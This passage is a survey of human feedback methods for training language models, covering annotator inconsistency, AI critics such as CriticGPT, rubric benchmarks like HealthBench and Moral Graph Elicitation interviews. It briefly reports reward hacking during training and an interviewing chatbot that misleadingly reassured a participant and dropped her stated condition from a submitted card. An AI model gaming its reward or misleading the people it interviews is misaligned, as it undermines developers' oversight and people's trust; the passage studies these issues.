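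Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

Most of the comparisons behind these figures involve different questions or different answers. The figures would be alarming if they came from asking people the same question twice.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different answers, which is how ratings are meant to work. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a larger set of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate of inconsistency rose to 55%. But fewer than 2,000 of PRISM's 68,371 answers duplicate another one, so nearly all of those pairs must contain two different answers.

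Even identical answers may have been shown alongside different alternatives. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After that, they saw two answers at a time from the model they had scored highest. A plain greeting might deserve a high score next to a garbled reply and a low one next to three friendlier greetings. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, scoring answers side by side often changed the winner, which suggests that such comparisons matter.

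The slider is another possible cause. Kirk and colleagues recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. One of the greeting's scores was 50, the middle of the scale. Several of Ghafouri and colleagues' other examples include a 50 too, such as a polite reply to a thank-you message that one person scored both 100 and 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who never moved it.

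The two scores may not come from different occasions. After the opening message, the two answers on each screen came from the same model, so a short reply could easily appear twice. A person might then have moved one slider to 100 and ignored the other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the greeting's scores as coming from separate occasions, but the filtering steps they list don't exclude duplicates on the same screen. PRISM labels each turn of a conversation, so researchers could check this.

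PluriHarms had nobody rate the same prompt twice, so it used seven pairs of similar prompts instead. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its eighth graders. People rated the second prompt 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected.

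The 35.7% inconsistency rate includes such differences. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, at least 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the expected direction. The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are a better test. Even among these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

The comparison also depends on a single researcher's judgment that those three pairs are equivalent. The reactor prompts probably aren't. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, and an engineer might have a legitimate reason to want more power but not to ignore alarms. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing. Its two prompts had average ratings of 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Without exact repeats, we can't tell how much of that difference came from the wording and how much would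 have appeared anyway.

### Sorting and filtering the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
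| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure comes from 44 cases in which the scores already differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the answers in RLHF data are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is overall.

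The types are also the researchers' interpretations. They reasoned that a greeting gives people no plausible basis for a preference, so they classified all 18 inconsistent scores for generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They classified the Kanye West case as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Both judgments are reasonable, but the scores alone can't rule out that the person was distracted.

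The finding about majority verdicts uses a different measure of consistency. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and compared that with the variation in a random selection of the same person's ratings.

A person can have good reasons to rate prompts on the same theme differently. Someone who rates a question about avoiding self-injury low and a request for methods high will vary more than someone who rates every mention of self-injury high. Excluding people whose ratings vary a lot could therefore exclude some of the most discerning annotators. This might also explain why the "more consistent" half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

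To see how filtering affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote on each prompt. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how they got 18.6% from these counts. Splitting the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially on prompts near the dividing line, so the percentage means little without that comparison.

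The examples show that some people give very different scores to the same or nearly the same item. But Ghafouri and colleagues' data don't show how often this happens or how much it affects a trained model.

### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to two objections. One is that people answer inconsistently simply because they aren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on a prompt's wording and content.

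This reply is only partly convincing. People can pass an attention check and lose interest a minute later, especially when the content is a greeting. The kidney study had stronger evidence against carelessness, because people spent more time on their unusual choices.

The other objection is that developers already have statistical tools for noisy data. For example, a reward model can estimate how erratic each annotator is and give erratic ones less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such tools exist but argue that a developer should discard a non-attitude, reword a question that leads people to construct an answer, and keep a genuine preference even if it is weak. A tool that treats all three as noise would miss these differences.

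That seems right in principle, but it requires a reliable way to tell the three apart. The researchers also argue that standard tools can't handle inconsistency that skews ratings in one direction, as it seems to when less consistent annotators give lower harm ratings. This argument depends on the theme-based measure, which may not measure inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting people by consistency would improve a reward model.

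### "Much better" and "slightly better"

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) has a more direct test. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to notes about the person's life and preferences, and the other without them. People could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same.

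Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time:

| Original choice | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |

With so few comparisons, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. But the gap fits the kidney studies, in which close decisions were also less stable. Some of the changes may be small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as not preferring the same answer.

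On the other hand, a language model had selected pairs of answers that differed greatly. The answers in ordinary pairs tend to be more alike, so choices between them might be even less stable.

The researchers responded by building and testing their reward model only on the "much better" choices, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had preferred one answer. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly. That is close to the 73.9% of the time that people repeated their own choices, but it doesn't mean the model is nearly perfect. Ignoring ties, people who choose their favorite with probability p will make the same choice twice with probability

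p² + (1 − p)²

If this equals 0.739, p is about 0.85, so a model that always predicted the favorite would be right about 85% of the time, well above 72.8%.

### Steady people and steady averages

People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time.

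Yet different annotators agreed much less about whether two answers had similar meanings (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than about whether they had similar forms (0.61). A researcher who looked only at the repeats would have missed this disagreement. We would expect this pattern if each person had a steady but different idea of what counts as the same meaning. It doesn't prove that measurement invariance failed, because people might also share a definition and apply it differently.

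Conversely, averages can be steady even when individual people's answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the average preferences from each half, with a reliability of 0.97–0.98. With enough judgments, people's random changes of mind tend to cancel out.

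A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone can therefore tolerate some inconsistency in individuals. Inconsistency matters more for a chatbot that learns each user's preferences, because there are far fewer judgments to average. Averaging also can't remove an error that most people share. If a question's wording pushes most people toward the same answer, both halves of the data will have the same bias.

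### The cost of asking again

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If a project collects 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person, but that isn't enough for a precise estimate. If someone gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Twenty repeats may be enough to flag a person who answers at random, but not to rank the others. With 100 repeats, the margin falls to about 8 points.

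Developers can also prevent some of the problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding an "unsure" option, and asking whether a greeting is acceptable instead of how good it is out of 100. To test the wording of a question, a developer can give one version to half the annotators and another to the rest. This requires no extra ratings, but it is hard to write two versions that mean the same thing, as the reactor prompts show.

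## Written critiques and grading criteria from experts

A critique can show where an answer goes wrong, what kind of fault it has and how to fix it. Asking for one is a more direct way to learn what people have in mind than asking them the same question twice, which can reveal that their answers are unstable but not what they were thinking.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from programming. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location starts with "/safedir". This is insecure, because a file in a different folder called "/safedir-private" would also pass. Four ways of asking might produce these data:

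| Method | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The other answer is better |
| Rating | 3 out of 7 |
| Marked passage | The line with the check, labeled "wrong" |
| Critique | The check is insecure, because someone could give another folder a similar name or use a symbolic link (a shortcut to a file elsewhere). Use a function that compares whole folder names. |

The first three entries are invented. The last summarizes a comment by CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in code. Only the critique explains why the check is insecure. It also suggests a repair, though a critic can correctly identify a fault and still get the fix wrong. The function CriticGPT recommended would stop the trick with similar names but not, by itself, the one with shortcuts.

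Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a compact answer full of typos could both score 0.8. A developer would want to shorten one and proofread the other, but couldn't tell from the scores which is which.

### OpenAI's critics for summaries and code

OpenAI's researchers first studied AI critiques as a way to help people notice faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. One critique pointed out that a summary had described a story as set in a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game.

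Labelers then listed as many faults as they could in new summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries were written by the model, people doing their best, and people who had deliberately hidden a fault.

Labelers found about 50% more faults when the model helped them. The share of the model's own summaries they found fault with rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

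They might simply have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers asked the people who had hidden the faults to check the critiques of their summaries:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the hidden fault | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

More than a quarter of the critiques were invalid, and that share was about the same with or without the model's help. Most of the additional faults that labelers found with help were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones. The largest group of additional faults concerned things the summary had left out.

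Critiques of code are harder to check, because a reviewer can easily miss the same bug as the critic. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code without knowing their source. They rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, missed any serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, through RLHF.

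The contractors who wrote critiques for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments and sometimes because they didn't know the software involved.

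CriticGPT's critiques also contained more false or trivial complaints than people's did. One faulted the "/safedir" function for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues describe the overall rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as "still quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments made fewer such complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors without help. Other contractors preferred these edited critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time.

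Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticized

A larger k favors longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which value would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

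They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, only the 24% is limited to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so CriticGPT could have raised the rate both by picking out worse answers and by showing contractors what was wrong with them. Its critiques could also have led some contractors to lower fair ratings.

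### Turning text into a training signal

RLHF trains a model on numbers, so developers who collect critiques have to decide how much of the text to keep. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange the methods by how much they compress it, from keeping the full critique to reducing it to a single score. Developers can use a critique in at least four ways:

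| What the developer does with the critique | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Reduces it to a score or a choice | To write answers that score high |
| Uses it to rewrite the answer | To write answers more like the new version |
| Has the model predict it | To recognize the fault |
| Shows it to the model along with the request | To write an answer that would earn a given comment |

The last method, from Luo and colleagues, trains a model to take a request and a comment and write the answer that received that comment. A user can later supply the comment they want the answer to receive, such as "correct, efficient and compact".

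Suppose the model normally writes a clumsy function 90% of the time and an elegant one 10% of the time, and that reviewers give this praise to 10% of the clumsy functions and 90% of the elegant ones. Praised clumsy functions and praised elegant ones then each make up 9% of all answers (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will write the elegant function half the time when a user asks for an answer that would earn the praise.

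### Learning from critiques without needing them later

People who use a chatbot usually want a good answer the first time, without having to criticize a draft. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore used critiques during training but tested the model without them. They call the approach RL from Text Feedback. Each round of training has three steps:

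1. The model answers a question and receives a reward between 0 and 1.
2. A judge writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and the critique, then tries again and receives another reward.

Training on the rewards from both attempts improved the second attempts, but it usually improved the first attempts little more than training without critiques did. The researchers therefore developed two methods that make more use of the critique.

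In self-distillation, the model learns to give its improved second answer in response to the original question alone. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is correct, their average is 0.25, and a correct second answer gets a weight of 0.75. The more common method subtracts the average reward of the second attempts instead. If all four of those are correct, each gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing even though the critiques worked.

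In principle, the calculation should also correct for the model having seen the critique before it wrote its second answer. Song and colleagues left this correction out because it made training unstable, and accepted a small bias.

In feedback prediction, the model learns to predict what the judge will write about its answer. Training adds a penalty to the usual objective:

−log P(critique | question, answer)

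The penalty is large when the model assigns the actual critique a low probability. Suppose the judge writes that the third step divides by the wrong number. Learning to predict this comment may help the model recognize the error, even without a corrected answer. Learning from critiques is especially useful when success is rare. Before training, the model solved only 0.1% of one type of puzzle, so rewards alone would give it about one success to learn from in every thousand attempts, while critiques can let it learn from each failure too.

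The table shows results for first attempts without critiques. The first four rows are percentages correct, and the last two are scores from 1 to 10:

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with critiques shown | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
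| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (after training on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods helped greatly with two of the puzzles and modestly with math. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

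An AI model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all the critiques. It is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, the model being trained, so some of the improvement may come from passing on the larger model's abilities. AI models also scored the creative writing. The experiment shows that detailed critiques can be good training data, but human critics might make fewer comments, as OpenAI's contractors did, or disagree about what needs fixing. Repeating the experiment with human critiques would show how much these differences matter.

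### Fresh feedback during training

A reward model tends to become less accurate as training continues, because the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Ye and Benton tried to correct this by updating the written feedback during training. An expert scores some answers and assesses them in detail in writing. A weaker reward model learns from these assessments and supplies the rewards for training. Later, the expert assesses some of the latest answers, and the reward model learns from the new assessments too.

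They tested this on 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B and plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. To find the largest possible improvement, they first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the stories' scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale, so a method that achieved 80% of the improvement would raise them by about 31 points.

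| Task | How the reward model learned | Share of the improvement | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | From guidance in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | From further training | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | From further training, with more data | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | From guidance in its prompt | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
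| Research plans | From further training | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model for stories on the expert's scores alone. Within 200 training steps of each update, the expert judged that the stories were getting worse, while their reward kept rising. Training on the written feedback alone worked as well as training on both the feedback and the scores.

This is strong evidence for collecting text, but the reward model trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the advantage may come from that reasoning rather than from the extra information in the feedback.

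The "expert" was again an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans. Human experts may apply less consistent standards, and they write more slowly. The smallest story experiment that reached 80% started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. If a person took ten minutes per story, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

### Marking what is wrong

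People can supply some of the same information faster by marking passages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), four annotators read pairs of long answers based on restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. The reasons for disliking a passage included factual errors, wordiness and a lack of depth.

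All this took 455 seconds per pair on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone. Most of the work in either case is reading two long answers carefully.

Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then corrected the disliked passages one at a time. If an annotator disliked three passages, this produced four versions of the answer and three training pairs, each with the newer version marked as preferred. The process turned 277 answers into 1,303 pairs.

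The researchers trained versions of Llama on different kinds of pairs, and people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new requests. Elo scores, which come from a formula much like Bradley–Terry, summarize the results:

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one correction | 1525 |
| Original answer and a version with every correction | 1612 |
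| Every step from the original to the final version | 1634 |

The last model's lead of 169 points over the one trained on ordinary choices means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, because there were only 263 human comparisons in total. The model trained only on original and final versions did almost as well, so the steps in between added little.

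People wrote the feedback this time, but an AI model wrote the corrections. The study didn't test Llama finding and correcting faults without human marks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the annotators. Most of the annotators' comments were ticks on a list, which contain less detail than the long critiques in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Ye and Benton.

The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all about which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that people who marked different passages might still have accepted each other's marks, because nobody had to mark every fault. That is plausible and would be easy to test by showing annotators each other's marks and asking whether they agree.

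### HealthBench

A critique applies to one answer, while a rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to the same question. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well AI models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a later collection of medical tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, using 48,562 different criteria in all. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions.

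*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for harmful content. The model's score is its total points, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available.

Here is an invented rubric for the patient who asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix the air trapped under their skin, with two invented answers:

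| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the surgery doesn't treat this condition | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Explains that the air often comes from a collapsed lung | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Advises urgent care if breathing gets harder | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Suggests that the surgery may help | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | | 14 | 7 |
| Score (out of 25 available points) | | 0.56 | 0.28 |

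Answer A scores higher only because of the penalty in the last criterion. Without that penalty, Answer B would score 15/25, or 0.60, and beat Answer A, even though Answer A gets the main point right. The weights therefore reflect a medical judgment about how much explaining the cause can make up for misleading advice about surgery.

Other tests allow less of this compensation. ClinConsensus, which covers Chinese medical cases, has 30 criteria for every case and requires answers to reach a threshold. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with patient records, counts a case as successful only if the agent passes every checkpoint. It has 670 checkpoints for 100 cases, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about half of the cases.

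Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that about 82% of the variation in disagreement was specific to the individual case. Several other influences each explained only about 3%. The odds of disagreement were twice as high in cases with uncertainty that more information could have reduced. For example, if physicians disagreed in 20% of the other cases, they would disagree in about 33% of these.

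Dropping a few unusual physicians therefore wouldn't solve the problem, although giving physicians more information about the patient might help a little. The study's other explanations don't account for the 82%, so some of it could come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but not for a panel that discusses hard cases.

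### Later versions and scores

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the original HealthBench and that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 59.8%. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%.

OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on conversations between clinicians and AI models. At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third of the cases came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. In July 2026, the highest score on LLM Reference, a site that tracks test results, was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since come out, so the best score is probably higher now. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable because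 the cases and the scoring differ.

OpenAI reported that its models outscored physicians on both versions. But a rubric rewards answers that cover many points, and a busy doctor may write only the most important one. Answer A above is correct and clear but loses 11 of the 25 points for what it leaves out. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which should reduce this problem, but a physician could still lose points for omitting something the patient didn't need.

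Developers also use rubrics for training, and *ClinAlign* (2026) tested how much physicians contribute to them. Training a model on rubrics drafted by AI raised its two HealthBench scores by 16.0 and 6.3 points. Training it on rubrics that physicians had revised raised them by 17.7 and 10.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI's drafts. Both the training and the test used rubrics, so the results don't show whether physicians would prefer the model's answers overall.

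### What experts leave out

Written critiques and rubrics capture only what experts can put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a friend's face, for example, without being able to describe how. An experienced doctor may likewise sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and the doctor's rubric would leave out any signs they couldn't identify.

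People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Written reasons for preferring a chatbot's answer, or for a moral choice, could be mistaken in the same way.

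Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in language models, which could often tell that a summary was flawed even when their critiques didn't identify the flaw. The gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. These were 2022 models, but the result is a reason to keep collecting overall judgments alongside critiques.

Critics also tend to report faults that are easy to name. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted. The contractors had to describe each bug, which probably favored bugs that could be explained in a sentence or two. McAleese and colleagues didn't study complex bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to difficult programming problems.

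CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked about nine times as many passages they disliked as they liked, and the corrections addressed only the disliked passages. A model trained this way may learn to avoid wordiness without learning what makes an explanation memorable.

Even when each criterion is sensible, a list can miss what makes an answer good as a whole. An answer could satisfy the whole emphysema rubric and still put the advice about urgent care in its last line, where a frightened patient might not see it. A similar problem arose in one version of Ye and Benton's experiment with stories, in which the expert model wrote rubrics for the reward model. Training on the first rubric improved the stories, but after later updates the rewards nearly reached their maximum while the expert's own scores stopped improving.

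Developers can look for criteria missing from a rubric by asking experts which answer they prefer overall, as well as asking them for the rubric. If a physician prefers the answer with the lower score, the developer can ask what the rubric left out. Sometimes the physician will name a new criterion. If not, the choice may still reflect something the physician knows but can't explain, so the developer should keep that choice in the data.

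## Interviewing people about their values

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, but often not why. An interviewer can ask why and follow up when the reply is vague. Interviews could help with the kidney studies, in which people often changed their answers about the same two patients and their choices didn't show what they were thinking.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to learn how people reason about such cases. Participants imagined advising a hospital committee. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices aloud. In one pair, taken from the repeated-choice study, Patient A would gain more years of life, but Patient B had waited two years longer. Fourteen of the 20 participants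 chose Patient A.

Many models of such choices multiply each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and add up the results. In a model like this, a second dependent always adds exactly as much as the first. The interviews revealed several kinds of reasoning that don't fit:

| What people said | Why a weighted sum misses it |
|---|---|
| Losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers or two | The first dependent counts for a lot, the second for nothing |
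| Waiting time matters only once it reaches about five years | The first few years count for nothing |
| A two-year difference in waiting is too small to matter | Small differences count for nothing |
| Children matter only if they, or the patient, are young | The weight of one fact depends on another |

Half of the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments.

People also had different reasons for the same choice. Some favored patients who had waited longer because they took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, while others thought it fair for those who wait longest to go first. If a test showed that a patient who had waited less time needed the kidney sooner, the first group would probably choose that patient, but the second might not.

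Better models can recover some of these rules from choices alone. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that first adjust each fact by a learned rule, such as a threshold, and then combine the results. These models predicted people's kidney choices at least as well as earlier models. The researchers learned from the interviews what kinds of rule to look for. But even a model that finds a five-year threshold doesn't reveal whether the person was thinking of urgency or fairness.

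People's own accounts were incomplete too. Many said they weighed the facts against each other but couldn't give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether something mattered. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant but, while comparing two patients, decided that working hours might indicate quality of life.

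### Moral Graph Elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents Moral Graph Elicitation, an attempt to turn interviews into something developers could use to train a model.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You need one that is open, and you want one quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but you care about intimacy for its own sake, so only intimacy is a value.

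Single words such as "honesty" are too vague to describe what a person values. One person who values honesty may pay attention to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener could misunderstand, and a third to whether their own words feel true to who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore describe a value as a list of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well. They put each list on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

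They tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive requests to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent whose 10-year-old won't do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes.

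### How one answer became a card

A chatbot built on GPT-4 conducted the interviews. In the interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, the participant began by saying that the girl should not have the abortion, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder.

The chatbot asked her about a decision of her own. She said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself, but that her faith had since matured. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and thought she hadn't fully considered the outcome. Now she would think about how others felt and look to the Bible for guidance.

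The chatbot then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit those beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions.

She accepted the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, but she still said no. It then asked whether the card was accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card, which doesn't mention this condition.

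The process clearly shaped this card a great deal. The card includes loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, and leaves out her fear, her worry and her original claim that an abortion kills someone. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, since the card became part of a shared graph intended for training a model that many people would use.

Some of the wording may have come from another participant. Before showing someone a new card, the system looks for an existing card that seems to express the same value, and shows that instead if it finds one. This is how the interviews with 500 people produced only 85 distinct values. One transcript isn't enough to tell how often people's conditions get lost. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a card, and that 95% felt the matched card represented them well.

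### Which card is wiser

The next step is to decide which cards should guide the model. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with other values.

To collect these judgments, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story about motivation, the narrator relies on discipline but feels exhausted and uninspired. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spends hours happily reading about it and concludes that curiosity works better. Participants read three such stories with the matching cards and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether each person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second for that context.

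PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, determines the winning card for each context. A card ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other highly ranked cards. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the votes for A over B also raise D's rank.

The winning value in the part of the graph about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which calls for ChatGPT to consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. An answer that began as an instruction not to have an abortion contributed to guidance that emphasizes the girl's conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as removing ideology to reach the value underneath. But someone who believes abortion is murder could reasonably object that the process removed their main point.

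PageRank is also supposed to give more influence to people with relevant experience, without anyone choosing experts in advance. Sixty participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one card, which about 13 of the 60 expressed.

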